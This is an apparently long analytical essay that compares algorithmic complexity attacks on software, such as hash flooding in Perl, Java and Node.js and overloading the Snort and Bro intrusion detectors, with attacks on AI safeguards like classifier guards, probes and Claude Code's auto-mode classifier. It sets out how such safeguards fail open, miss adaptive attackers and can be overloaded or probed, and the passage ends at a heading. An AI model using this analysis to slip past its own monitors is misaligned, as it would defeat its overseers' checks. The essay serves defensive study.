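# Algorithmic complexity attacks as a model for attacks on AI safeguards

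## Rare inputs that break systems which normally work

An algorithmic complexity attack is a denial-of-service attack that exploits the gap between a program's usual and longest possible running times. The attacker chooses inputs that make the program do far more work than usual, so the attack needs less traffic than a conventional one, which overwhelms a server by volume. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) presented these attacks as a distinct class and demonstrated them against a web cache, the programming language Perl and a network intrusion detector. It noted that such attacks succeed even against code in memory-safe languages. The attacker needs no bug of the usual kind, because the program runs as written but takes far too long.

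Companies that run large AI models have since added safeguards, which are components that check a model's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block, flag or stop them. Safeguards also work fairly well on ordinary traffic but fail on uncommon inputs, and some people look for those inputs. This resemblance makes the older history of attacks on software a candidate model for attacks on AI safeguards. The comparison is appealing because much of that history is public and some of its mathematics is exact. But a program that takes too long fails in a different way from a safeguard that reaches the wrong verdict, so lessons about one may not apply to the other.

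### Average case and worst case

Programs use hash tables to store items and find them again by a key, such as a name or a web address. The program turns the key into a number called the hash value, usually 32 bits long, and divides it by the number of available slots, called buckets. The remainder gives the item's bucket. Two keys collide when they land in the same bucket. In the common design, each bucket holds a list of its items, and before adding a new key the program goes through the list to check that the key isn't already there.

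Suppose a program inserts 1,000 keys into a table with a few thousand buckets. If the keys spread out evenly, most buckets hold one key or none, and the whole job takes about 1,000 steps. If all the keys land in the same bucket, the program compares each new key with every earlier one, for a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 999, or 499,500 comparisons. For n keys the sum is n(n−1)/2, which grows as n², so doubling the number of keys roughly quadruples the work. The bad case takes roughly 500 times as many steps as the normal one at 1,000 keys, and roughly 50,000 times as many at 100,000 keys. Crosby and Wallach used this effect to turn a two-second job in Perl into one that took almost two hours.

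The bad case, in which all n keys land in the same bucket, is very unlikely when the keys are random. The first key can land in any of the b buckets, and each of the other n−1 keys has a 1/b chance of landing in the same one. The probability of the bad case is therefore (1/b)^(n−1), the figure that Crosby and Wallach give. With 1,000 buckets and only ten keys, it is 1 in 10²⁷. A tester who tried a billion random sets of ten keys every second would expect to wait about 30 billion years to see it once. Given these odds, it is understandable that designers chose algorithms for their common behaviour, "expecting the worst-case to never occur in practice".

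That expectation holds for random keys, but it doesn't apply to keys that somebody chose. An attacker who knows the hash function can compute colliding keys, or at worst search for them exhaustively, and can do this ahead of time on another machine. Security depends on how hard it is to find a bad input on purpose, while random testing estimates only how likely one is to turn up by chance. A million random tests without a failure are good evidence that the system will handle ordinary traffic, but almost no evidence that it will withstand an adversary.

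The formula also gives the probability of the worst possible outcome, but an attack need only cause bad behaviour, as Blair, Mambretti and colleagues (2020) note in *HotFuzz*, a study of automated searches for such weaknesses in Java libraries. If a tenth of 100,000 keys collide, those 10,000 keys alone require about 50 million comparisons. Crosby and Wallach make a similar calculation for an attacker who is unsure how many buckets the table has. The attacker divides n keys among c guesses, and the n/c keys that fit the right guess still require on the order of (n/c)² comparisons.

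Bad inputs can also occur without an attacker. An unbalanced binary tree, another common way of storing items, takes about n log n steps to build from n keys in random order, but about n² steps if the keys are already sorted. Sorted lists are a tiny fraction of all possible orderings, but people produce them every day. A pathological input is a rare input that makes a normally working system fail, regardless of who sent it or why. A worst-case input is a pathological input that makes a program do the most work possible for an input of that size.

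Whether a program is slow enough to count as failing is partly a matter of judgement. Fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program random inputs until it crashes or hangs, has a good record of finding memory bugs, where a crash is easy to recognise. Slowness is harder to classify. A delay of several milliseconds may be serious for a financial trading program but harmless for a web service that handles requests in the background, so Blair and colleagues had to set a threshold and accept some false alarms.

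### What the attacker needs

Crosby and Wallach list three conditions for an attack on a hash table.

1. The hash function is deterministic and the attacker knows it.
2. The attacker can predict or supply all of the input to that function.
3. Enough of the attacker's input reaches the victim to slow it down.

Crosby and Wallach argue that a defender must assume the attacker has the source code, and so cannot rely on keeping the algorithm secret. A defender can instead use a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret random value chosen when the program starts. An outsider who has read all the code still cannot predict which inputs will collide.

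Squid, the web cache in their study, illustrates the second condition. In one mode, it hashed each web address together with an internal counter, which an attacker could not necessarily predict. When Squid ran as part of a cluster, it left the counter out, so the attacker controlled the entire hash input. Nobody seems to have intended the counter as a security measure.

A work cap is a fixed bound on the time, steps or input size that an operation may use. The Apache web server added one after attackers exploited its method for joining repeated header fields in a web request, in which the work grew as n² for n fields. Apache kept the method but limited each request to 100 fields by default, which kept n small enough that the n² growth no longer mattered.

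The attacker needs all three conditions at once, so a defender only has to remove one, and can choose whichever is cheapest.

### When the slow program is a check

A slow hash table still gives the right answer eventually, but slowness is a bigger problem when a program has to check something while other parts of the system wait for the result. A check can fail by being too slow, by missing something harmful (a false negative) or by blocking something harmless (a false positive). Published comparisons of AI guards use the same division. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports the guards' latency, the share of unsafe content they catch and the share of safe content they allow.

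A classifier's false positives and false negatives trade off against each other, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to approve the agent's riskier actions. Its first stage is fast and errs towards blocking. It blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of a small collection of dangerous ones. A second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged. With both stages running, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the false-negative rate rose to 17%.

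The collection held only 52 dangerous actions, so the 17% is a rough estimate. It is also an average-case figure in the sense used above, because the actions came from sessions in which the agent had been overeager on a user's behalf and nobody was looking for actions the classifier would miss. It doesn't measure how often a determined adversary would succeed, just as performance on random keys doesn't measure performance on keys an adversary has chosen.

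Slowness can also lead to either of the other two failures, depending on what the system does when a check does not finish. The system fails open if it lets the item through and fails closed if it refuses it. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw that arises because designers want a product to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. The entry's example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine that should receive it. An attacker can use up the memory for the switch's address table by flooding it with false entries. The switch may then fall back to broadcasting everything, which lets an eavesdropper read other people's messages.

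Both policies exist in current AI products. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for its Azure OpenAI service explains that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response then includes an error message, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code's auto mode does not approve an action if its classifier is overloaded or returns a reply that the software cannot parse. If the conversation is too long for the classifier, the user gets an ordinary approval prompt, or the run stops if no user is present.

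Failing closed has a drawback too, since anyone who can stall the check can stop legitimate work. Anthropic limits this by letting file reads, searches and edits inside the user's working directory skip the classifier, so an outage blocks only part of the agent's work. Some programs avoid this dilemma. Crosby and Wallach found a DNS cache, a program that remembers the addresses of websites, that stopped searching a list after 100 entries and treated the item as absent, which led only to one fresh lookup. A safeguard rarely has such a harmless default, because an unfinished check leaves it with an item that may be dangerous.

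### The safeguards around AI models

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. The safeguards differ considerably in cost and in what an attacker can do to them.

A classifier guard scores a text for harm and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Microsoft runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through neural classifiers that rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity.

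A probe is a small classifier that does a similar job from inside a language model. Its input is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces while processing a text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a language model instructed to do the same job, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model lowered the error rate further, though with wide error bars. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) likewise puts a probe in front of a separate classifier.

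Probes also have pathological inputs, some of which are not malicious. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and had to design new kinds of probe to handle long texts.

A reasoning guard is a language model that writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, which label content under a developer's written policy and can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. Writing the analysis takes time, so OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models where label quality matters more than latency. TechInformed reported OpenAI's caution that they can be too slow and compute-intensive to run on all content.

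A monitor watches traffic or behaviour and raises alerts, whether or not it can block anything itself. Azure OpenAI runs one alongside its filter to look for patterns of use that suggest a breach of the service's terms. Rate limits apply regardless of content. When a Claude Code subscriber's allowance runs out, the software refuses further requests until a set time. Auto mode has a limit more closely tied to safety. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and hands over to a human. Such limits set an attacker's query budget, the number of attempts they can make before the system slows them down, bans the account or makes further attempts too expensive.

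Products now rely on these components a fair amount. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier's verdict replaces the approval prompt by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

### Slow programs and wrong verdicts

The three conditions for a hash-table attack hold for some AI guards more than others. Attackers can know some guards fully. OpenAI published the weights (the internal numbers that determine behaviour) of its reasoning guards, and the AI safety researcher David Krueger told Fortune (2025) that this could help attackers as well as defenders. If a guard is unpublished, an attacker has to learn about it by sending queries and observing the results. Attackers' control of the input also varies. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the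 contents of the files and web pages it has read, partly so that hostile text in them never reaches the classifier.

The third condition changes most when the model is applied to AI safeguards. An attack on a hash table needs thousands of colliding keys, but one request that a guard wrongly passes may be enough to cause harm. The attacker may still need many tries to find it.

A deeper difference is that programmers can prove more about a hash table than about a classifier. They can work out a hash table's worst case on paper and repair it with a guarantee. For a suitable family of keyed hash functions, the odds that any two given keys collide stay below a known small bound, whatever keys the attacker picks. No comparable description exists of the harmful texts that a given classifier will score as safe. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success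 of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite recent work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. The classifier's failures are also far more common, with a miss rate of 17% rather than 1 in 10²⁷.

Some of what is known about attacks that slow programs down may apply almost literally to reasoning guards, whose running time depends on how much they write. For other guards, where the concern is wrong verdicts rather than slowness, the comparison has to rest on the attacker's position: what the attacker knows, how much of the input the attacker controls and how many attempts the system allows. Software engineers have spent more than two decades taking those advantages away from people who attack hash tables, pattern matchers and network monitors, and some of their fixes held up much better than others. The comparison is useful if the fixes that held up have workable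 counterparts for a guard whose mistakes nobody can list in advance.

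## Hash flooding in web servers, 2003 to 2026

Hash flooding means sending a program many keys that land in the same bucket of a hash table, so that each insertion becomes slow. Programmers have known about it since the late 1990s and have tried several repairs, some of which failed. Simple arithmetic shows how much each repair achieves, so hash flooding is a good first case for studying which kinds of defence last.

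### The Perl experiment

Crosby and Wallach measured how much a long chain of colliding keys slows down Perl 5.6.1 and Perl 5.8.0, which used different hash functions. For each version, they prepared about 90,000 strings that all had the same hash value under its hash function, then loaded both sets into both versions.

Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds of processor time to load the strings aimed at it, and Perl 5.8.0 took 6,838 seconds to load its own set. Each version loaded the other's set in under 2 seconds. The two sets therefore served as controls for each other, showing that the strings were slow to load only in the version whose hash function sent them all to one bucket.

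With 90,000 strings in one chain, Perl makes about n²/2, or 4.05 billion, comparisons. Over 6,506 seconds, that is roughly 1.6 microseconds per comparison. Doubling the number of strings to 180,000 would raise the comparisons to about 16.2 billion and the running time from under two hours to more than seven. The attacker would only have to send twice as much data, about 4 MB instead of 2 MB at 24 characters per string.

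The attacker also does the difficult computation before the attack. Crosby and Wallach spent about one hour of processor time searching for collisions in the two hash functions. For Perl 5.6.1, they found 46 short strings that each returned the function's internal state to its starting value, so any sequence of them did the same. Joining these strings in every possible sequence of three, with repeats allowed, gave 46³, or about 97,000, colliding strings without further searching, more than the 90,000 they needed.

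Every copy of Perl 5.6.1 used the same hash function, so an attacker could search for colliding strings once and use them against any copy. The attacker did not need to know how many buckets a table had, because strings with identical hash values share a bucket in a table of any size.

### From the 2003 warning to the 2011 demonstrations

Few language developers acted on the result. The German security consultancy n.runs (2011) reports that the developers of Perl and of CRuby 1.9, a version of the standard Ruby interpreter, added randomness to their hash functions because of the 2003 paper. PHP, Java, Python and Microsoft's ASP.NET still had predictable hash functions in 2011.

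The evidence from 2003 probably made the danger easy to underestimate. Crosby and Wallach had loaded their strings directly into the Perl interpreter, not through a website. Their attack on Squid, the web cache, had a much smaller effect: about 143,000 chosen addresses took 14.57 minutes to load, compared with 10.55 minutes for random ones. They conceded that this was no "smoking gun". An attack also seemed to require close study of each target, since a program may process its input several times before it reaches a hash table. In the DNS server BIND, four layers of code separated the input from the hash table. Some designers also avoided safer hash functions because they expected them to be slow.

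Alexander Klink of n.runs and Julian Wälde of the Technical University of Darmstadt removed most of these doubts in December 2011, at the annual Chaos Communication Congress. They pointed out that web platforms automatically put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table, for the convenience of the people who write the websites. An attacker no longer had to study individual sites, because any site that accepted forms on an affected platform was vulnerable to a single request. The n.runs advisory gives these measurements:

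| Platform | Size of request | Processor time used | Traffic needed to keep one core busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP 5 | about 500 KB | 60 seconds, where a time limit stops it | 70–100 kbit/s |
| Plone (Python) | 1 MB | about 7 minutes | about 20 kbit/s |
| Tomcat 6 (Java) | 2 MB | about 44 minutes | about 6 kbit/s |
| Ruby frameworks | 2 MB | about 6 hours | 850 bit/s |

By the same estimates, an attacker with one gigabit connection could occupy about 10,000 processor cores running PHP, or a million running Ruby.

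oCERT (2011), which coordinated the disclosure, attributed the problem to predictable collisions combined with a lack of limits on the number of form parameters. The vendors' repairs divided along the same line. The developers of CRuby and JRuby (a version of Ruby that runs on Java) released updates with randomised hash functions. Tomcat's developers left the hash function alone and capped the number of parameters in a request. Oracle decided that Java itself needed no fix, although it promised an update to its own web server, Glassfish.

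### Random seeds that did not help

The secret random value in a keyed hash is usually called the seed. Each server has its own, so strings that collide on one server shouldn't collide on another.

Even a strong hash function does not prevent hash flooding if it is public. Cryptographers design functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 so that nobody can find two inputs with the same full output. But a hash table reduces that output to a bucket number, and it has few enough buckets that an attacker can find collisions by trial and error. Crosby and Wallach found about five collisions a second for MD5 in a table with 512,000 buckets, using a 450 MHz processor.

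A secret seed isn't enough either if the function uses it badly. Python's developers added an option for random seeds in April 2012. That September, Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) reported in *SipHash* that they could efficiently recover the whole 128-bit seed from only two outputs of the function. Their attack worked in tests on both of the new Python releases.

At the end of that year, Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet demonstrated a different defect in MurmurHash, a fast and widely used function, in *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*. MurmurHash splits a string into blocks, scrambles each block, and combines the result with a running value that starts from the seed. The scrambling doesn't involve the seed, so an attacker can prepare pairs of blocks that have the same overall effect whatever the running value is. Strings made from such blocks collide under every seed, so the attacker doesn't need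 to learn the secret seed.

oCERT (2012) listed Ruby, JRuby, Rubinius (another version of Ruby), Oracle's Java development kit and OpenJDK as affected, although OpenJDK did not use the vulnerable function by default. Ruby's developers had been quicker than most to randomise, and they now had to repair the repair. The designers of MurmurHash had aimed for speed and an even spread of ordinary strings. Adding a seed didn't make it unpredictable to somebody who had studied it.

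### Universal hashing

Crosby and Wallach had recommended universal hashing, a method backed by a proof. Carter and Wegman introduced it in 1979. It uses a family of hash functions, and the seed determines which one the program uses. For any two different strings, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the family makes them collide must be below some small number ε.

This condition is enough to defeat an attacker who must choose the strings before learning anything about the seed. Suppose the attacker sends 90,000 strings to a table with 100,000 buckets, and ε is about 1/100,000. Each string then shares its bucket with about 0.9 others on average (89,999 × 1/100,000). In the Perl experiment, each string shared its bucket with all 89,999 others.

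In the original construction, the program multiplies each piece of the string by its own secret number, adds up the products and a secret constant, and takes the remainder after division by a large prime. The extra arithmetic slows hashing somewhat. In the test that Crosby and Wallach considered most realistic, one tuned version processed 33 MB per second, while a trivial and insecure function processed 50. But hashing is only part of what a program does. When they put another universal function into Perl, two scripts that did little except use hash tables ran no more than 10% faster or slower than before.

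Aumasson and Bernstein questioned whether the condition matches what real attackers can do, because an attacker who can watch the server doesn't have to choose strings blindly. Looking up a string takes slightly longer if it collides with one already in the table, and repeated queries can make the difference measurable. Many applications also list a table's contents in hash order, which reveals similar information. The simple construction of products and sums is linear, so each collision the attacker detects gives an equation about the secret numbers. With a moderate number of equations, the attacker can solve for the secret numbers and compute as many collisions as needed. The theorem about universal hashing remains true, but it doesn't cover strings that an attacker picks after seeing how earlier ones behaved.

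### What SipHash guarantees and what it costs

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash to address this problem. They started from the worst exposure they could think of, a server that reveals the bucket number of any string on request. To be safe even then, a hash function has to be a pseudorandom function. An attacker who doesn't know the seed, but can see the outputs for any inputs they choose, cannot distinguish such a function from one that assigns outputs at random, so they cannot predict where a new string will land.

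The seed has 128 bits, so an attacker who tries 2ˢ different seeds finds the right one with probability 2^(s−128). Even 2⁸⁰ attempts succeed with a probability of only one in 2⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion.

Unlike the bound for universal hashing, the strength of SipHash is a conjecture. Aumasson and Bernstein believe that SipHash is a pseudorandom function because they tried to break it and failed. In one test, they changed a single bit and looked for traces of the change in the output. In samples of about a billion, they found many traces after three rounds of scrambling but none after four or more. The recommended version applies two rounds to each block of input and four more at the end. Aumasson and Bernstein also defined weaker versions with fewer rounds and invited other cryptographers to attack them. Defenders who want a proof can use universal hashing, but its proof assumes that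 the attacker sees nothing, while the conjecture about SipHash covers an attacker who sees a great deal.

SipHash is a little slower than functions designed only for speed. On an AMD desktop processor, SipHash took 141 cycles to hash a 16-byte string, against 82 for Google's CityHash, 126 for SpookyHash and 600 for MD5. The comparison with MD5 mattered because programmers had assumed that cryptographic strength would make hash tables unacceptably slow.

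Even when a table uses a perfect pseudorandom function, an attacker who can see bucket numbers can send random strings and keep the ones that land in the same bucket. In a table with ℓ buckets, each further collision takes about ℓ attempts, so n colliding strings take about nℓ attempts, or roughly n² if the table has about as many buckets as the attacker wants collisions. In that case, a million attempts would produce a chain of about a thousand strings, compared with a million if the function were predictable. The secret seed thus reduces the longest chain an attacker can build to roughly the square root of the number of strings sent.

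### When the seed leaks

perl11's *The dangerous SipHash myth* objects that SipHash gives no protection of its own, because everything depends on the secrecy of the seed. Somebody who has the seed can find large numbers of colliding keys within minutes by trial and error, whatever the hash function. And there are several ways to get information out of a running program. Some Perl installations had a debugging option that printed the seed at startup, and in a running Perl process the seed sits at a known place in memory. The order in which a program lists a table's entries reveals something about their positions, as do differences in timing.

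Aumasson and Bernstein's design already accounts for the last two of these, listing order and timing. Both reveal which strings share a bucket, but if SipHash is as strong as its designers believe, an attacker can't use that information to find the seed and is left with the slower attack, which has the square-root limit. They give no comparable answer for the debugging option or readable memory, and their security claims explicitly exclude attackers who obtain bits of the seed. They do offer a way to limit the damage, which is to give every table its own seed. This takes almost no extra space and forces an attacker to start again for each table.

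Attackers can also infer a seed from outside if the hash function is weak. Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, worked on V8, Google's JavaScript engine, and Node.js, which uses V8 to run JavaScript on servers. He first found that he could work out V8's seed from response times when he was on the same machine as the server. He and the V8 team agreed that such a limited attack didn't merit further work. A year later, his *HashWick V8 Vulnerability* described a version meant for servers on the public internet. His demonstration sent about 2 GB of data and found the seed within a couple of minutes.

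V8 was an easy target because its seed had only 32 bits, so a laptop could try every value in about a minute, and because its hash was not a pseudorandom function. Indutny recommended switching to SipHash or something equally strong and using a 64-bit seed, which V8's developers had already introduced by the time he published. His result supports perl11's warning that seeds leak, but it also supports the case for SipHash, since the attack relied on a weakness that SipHash was designed to remove.

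### Repairs that need no secret

Other repairs work even if the attacker knows everything about the program. The simplest is to stop searching a long chain. In July 1998, Alexander Peslyak, who writes as Solar Designer, noticed that an attacker could choose addresses that collided in the hash table of his program for detecting port scans, which are attempts to find open entry points on a machine. His solution, quoted by Aumasson and colleagues, was to limit the number of collisions and discard the oldest entry when a chain reached the limit. The following year, Bernstein gave his DNS cache its limit of 100 entries per chain and used the name "hash flooding" in a code comment.

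Both programs could discard some data and still work. Peslyak considered the loss acceptable for port scans because his program couldn't detect all of them anyway, but he warned that it might not be acceptable for other kinds of attack. A programming language's built-in hash tables can't discard anything, because programs that use them rely on getting every item back.

A limit on input works one step earlier. Tomcat's cap allowed 10,000 parameters per request by default, which n.runs thought sufficient. A 2 MB form can hold roughly 200,000 ten-byte keys, which would need about 20 billion comparisons if they all collided. With 10,000 keys the number falls to about 50 million, and the 44 minutes that n.runs measured would shrink to six or seven seconds. The attack would still work. But because each request would cause a 400th of the work with a twentieth of the data, keeping a processor core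 busy would take about 20 times as much traffic as before.

Limits on running time are similar. PHP's time limit cut a request that might have run for four hours to 30 or 60 seconds, but the attacker could send another.

Input limits also have to cover every route to a hash table. Rack, a component that Ruby websites use to handle requests, limited the total size of the keys in a form. In 2012 Martin Boßlet, a member of the Ruby core team, tried to show that the MurmurHash collisions could stall a website, and this limit blocked his first attempt. He succeeded by sending the keys as JSON, a common data format that the limit didn't cover. PHP's limit on incoming keys didn't cover JSON and other formats either, as perl11 notes. Aumasson and colleagues concluded that developers should "fix it at the root", in the hash function, because programs use hash tables in too many places for anyone to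 guard each one.

Java's developers first added an alternative hash function for strings. Duigou (2013) points out in *JEP 180* that it helped only when the keys were strings. It also required Java to store an extra field. The developers removed the function in Java 8, according to *Collections Framework Enhancements in Java SE 8*. When many keys collide in one bucket, Java now stores them in a balanced tree, a branching structure in which each comparison rules out about half of the remaining items.

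A balanced tree of 90,000 items is about 17 levels deep. Inserting all of them takes at most about 1.5 million comparisons (90,000 × 17), while a chain takes 4 billion. DZone reported a benchmark in which every key landed in the same bucket. The time for one lookup grew in proportion to the number of keys in Java 7, but only with the logarithm of that number in Java 8.

Attackers can still cause as many collisions as they like in Java 8, but they gain very little from them, and a leaked seed would make no difference. The tree does make the table more complex, and Aumasson and colleagues report that programmers disliked the idea because it gives up the simplicity that made hash tables attractive. But of all these repairs, the tree depends least on guesses about the attacker, because it needs no secret, discards nothing, and protects a table however the keys arrive.

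### How the flaw returned to Node.js

V8's developers used a secret seed to defend against hash flooding, but later changes to the software undid this protection more than once. V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…* describes the first time. V8 can start faster by loading a snapshot, a saved copy of its initial memory, which cut startup from more than 200 milliseconds to under 3. But the snapshot contained hash tables built with a particular seed, and changing the seed afterwards would have corrupted them. The engineers who introduced random seeds after the 2011 disclosure warned of this in the notes to their change, and Node.js stopped using snapshots.

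In 2015 a user complained that Node.js had become slower at one task. Some people in the discussion didn't remember why snapshots had been disabled, and one confused the hash seed with another random value that V8 does renew after loading a snapshot. The developers re-enabled snapshots, which gave every copy of a given release the same hash seed. CIRCL's *fkie_cve-2017-11499* (2017) lists affected versions from Node.js 4.0 to 8.1.3.

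Nobody noticed the problem until May 2017, when engineers from V8 and two other Google teams discussed it. Node.js turned snapshots off again and added an automated test to catch the problem if it returned. V8's developers then found a way to make snapshots safe while keeping their speed. After loading a snapshot, V8 now picks a new seed and rebuilds the affected tables. The developers describe the effect on performance as insignificant.

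The second return, CVE-2025-27209, came with Node.js 24, which included a version of V8 that had changed its hash function again, this time to a fast one called rapidhash. Cheung explains in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* that a gap in the configuration left rapidhash's internal constants written into the code, where anyone could read them. An attacker could produce collisions without knowing the seed, as with MurmurHash in 2012. Node.js temporarily went back to the older seeded function. Gus Caplan, of the rival project Deno, later added code to V8 that generates the constants at random.

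According to Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025), the V8 team didn't consider this a security vulnerability, while Node.js rated it high severity. Both positions make sense for the product each team had in mind. In a browser, a malicious page usually slows down only its own tab, which the user can close. A Node.js server handles many people's requests on one thread, so a single slow request delays everyone else's.

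Mate Marjanović, who had reported the 2025 flaw, then found another, CVE-2026-21717, that the earlier fixes had not covered. V8 treats short strings of digits, such as "1234", differently from other text. It computed their hash values from the number and the length of the string, with no seed, which made collisions trivial to predict. About 2 MB of chosen input could stall JSON parsing for around half a minute on a powerful laptop. According to the project's advisory, reposted by Schaumann (2026) in *NodeJS Security Releases fixes High, 5 Medium, 2 Low severity issues*, JSON parsing is the most common trigger, since many servers parse JSON from strangers. Node.js rated the flaw medium, partly because the attack doesn't work equally well against every server.

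### Why the 2026 repair had to be reversible

V8's developers couldn't simply extend their ordinary seeded hash to these strings, because V8 also uses the hash value to look up the number a string represents. When a program needs the number for "1234", V8 reads it from the stored hash value, which is faster than parsing the characters again. The number can't be recovered from the output of a function like SipHash, so using one would have slowed down many of the most frequent operations in JavaScript.

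Joyee Cheung, who developed the repair, therefore needed a keyed permutation, a rule that rearranges all the possible values, about 16.8 million in this case, so that no two end up in the same place and anyone who holds the secret can reverse the process. Her design mixes the upper half of the number's bits into the lower half, then multiplies the number by a secret odd value. It does this three times and ends with a final mixing step. V8 can undo every step with a few quick calculations.

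She measured how well candidate designs spread a small change in the input across the output, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1,000 means no spreading at all. Using only XOR, a bit-by-bit operation, to combine the number with a secret scored 1,000. Two rounds of her design averaged 7.92 over 50 sets of random secrets, but one set scored 40.37. With three rounds, the average fell to 0.50 and the worst score to 1.68, so she used three. The finished repair changed performance by no more than 0.2% in four standard JavaScript benchmarks.

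Cheung acknowledges that good spreading doesn't prove that an attacker can't predict the function. She calls the result "minimally HashDoS resistant" and says this depends on the attacker not being able to see hash values. She argues that V8 never exposes them to network users, and that variable network delays, memory clean-up and server load usually make it impractical to infer them from timing. Other users' data in the same table also makes collisions harder to plan. Aumasson and Bernstein had instead assumed that attackers might see every bucket number, so that nobody would have to check how much a given application reveals.

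Indutny recovered a V8 seed from response times, which is a reason to be cautious about Cheung's assumption. But he attacked a smaller seed and an older hash function, so his result doesn't show that the new design would fail. Size limits also protect many servers. Express, a popular framework for Node.js, accepts request bodies of up to 100 KB by default, a twentieth of the 2 MB used in the 2026 demonstration. If the work grows with the square of the input size, a 100 KB attack would occupy the server for less than a tenth of a second, even with the old hash.

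## Overloading network intrusion detectors so that they miss attacks

A network intrusion detector reads the packets (the small units in which computers send data) that enter an organisation's network, compares them with descriptions of known attacks, and raises an alert when it finds a match. Stalling a detector does more harm than stalling a web server by hash flooding, which keeps visitors waiting, because traffic can pass a stalled detector without inspection. The detector often works on a copy of the traffic, in which case the original packets reach their destination even if it hasn't finished checking them.

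The detector therefore has to keep pace with the network. Unprocessed packets wait in a queue, and once the queue is full, the operating system discards new arrivals. If 50 packets arrive each second and the detector can process only 24, it will eventually miss about 52% of them, however good its rules are. In effect it fails open, even if nobody chose that policy. Other detectors sit in the path of the traffic so that they can block attacks. If they can't keep up, the network loses legitimate packets too, which is closer to failing closed.

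*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) describes how an intruder can evade a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) by making two attacks at once. The real attack targets a machine inside the network, while the other overloads the detector and slows it down so that the real one goes unnoticed.

### The Bro experiment

Besides Perl and Squid, Crosby and Wallach attacked Bro, an open-source detector since renamed Zeek. Bro kept a hash table of which outside addresses had contacted which ports so that it could recognise port scans. Its hash function used XOR to combine the address and port number and included no secret, so colliding packets were easy to compute. An attacker who could forge source addresses controlled 48 bits of the input. The hash value had 32 bits, so 2^(48−32), or 65,536, different packets shared any given value.

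On the test machine, Bro normally processed about 1,200 connection requests a second, but only 24 a second with the colliding packets. About 65,000 of these packets took 44.5 minutes of processor time, all but 43 seconds of it in the hash table's code. The same number of random packets took 52 seconds.

For this measurement, Bro read packets only as fast as it could process them, so it finished late but missed nothing. On a live network, Bro couldn't slow the traffic down. A stream of 16 kb/s, a fraction of a dial-up modem's capacity, made it drop 31% of the packets. When Crosby and Wallach changed the order of the packets so that each search went further along the chain, the same bandwidth made it drop 71%. Ten times as much bandwidth raised the figure only to 78%.

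The 71% loss is an average over periods when Bro received nearly all traffic and periods when it received almost none. As the chain of colliding entries grew, Bro fell behind and its queue filled, so the system dropped virtually all new traffic while Bro worked through the backlog. Bro then began accepting packets again, but the chain was now longer, so the next delay was worse. This cycle arose because Bro added a connection request to the table only after waiting for a reply and receiving none. Crosby and Wallach had shortened that wait from five minutes to 30 seconds to speed up their tests, and they expected longer and larger swings at the normal setting.

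The test machine ran at only 450 MHz. About 400 kb/s of arbitrary connection requests would have overwhelmed it, so choosing the packets carefully reduced the bandwidth an attacker needed by a factor of about 25. Bro was tracking only port scans, and a production installation would have had more work to do. A more serious limitation is that the network was otherwise idle, so the only packets Bro dropped were the experimenters' own. Crosby and Wallach only inferred that Bro would also have missed a real intrusion.

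### Why retries multiply in Snort

Smith and colleagues tested that inference on Snort, an open-source detector said to have more than 150,000 active users. They exploited Snort's rule matching, which did not use a hash table.

A Snort rule is a list of conditions that a packet must meet. For example, a rule might require four pieces of text, A, B, C and D, in that order. Snort finds an A, looks for a B anywhere after it, then a C, then a D. If it finds no D, it goes back and tries the alternatives, because in some rules a different A or B could still lead to a complete match. If a packet contains three As, then three Bs, then three Cs, but no D, Snort looks for D 27 times (3 × 3 × 3). With 100 of each, it looks a million times. Smith and colleagues could make Snort evaluate some conditions hundreds of millions of times while it checked one packet against one rule.

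In general, a rule with k conditions of this kind can take on the order of nᵏ steps for a packet of n bytes. Doubling the packet's size multiplies the work by 2ᵏ, which is 16 if k is four. Smith and colleagues measured almost exactly that increase when Snort joined two packets before inspecting them. Rule writers add the extra conditions to keep false alarms low, but each one can also raise the exponent.

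Smith and colleagues found that about 8% of the 3,812 rules in their copy of Snort, or roughly 300, were vulnerable to some degree. They concentrated on the most severe cases and published measurements for seven rules. The attack packets took between 884 and 1.5 million times as long to process as average traffic. At the high end, Snort would need nearly a year to process a gigabyte of them, compared with about 21 seconds for a gigabyte of ordinary traffic. The largest slowdown involved a rule for email, and Snort takes longer to inspect email than most traffic. Those attack packets took about 233,000 times as long to process as ordinary email.

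### The live test

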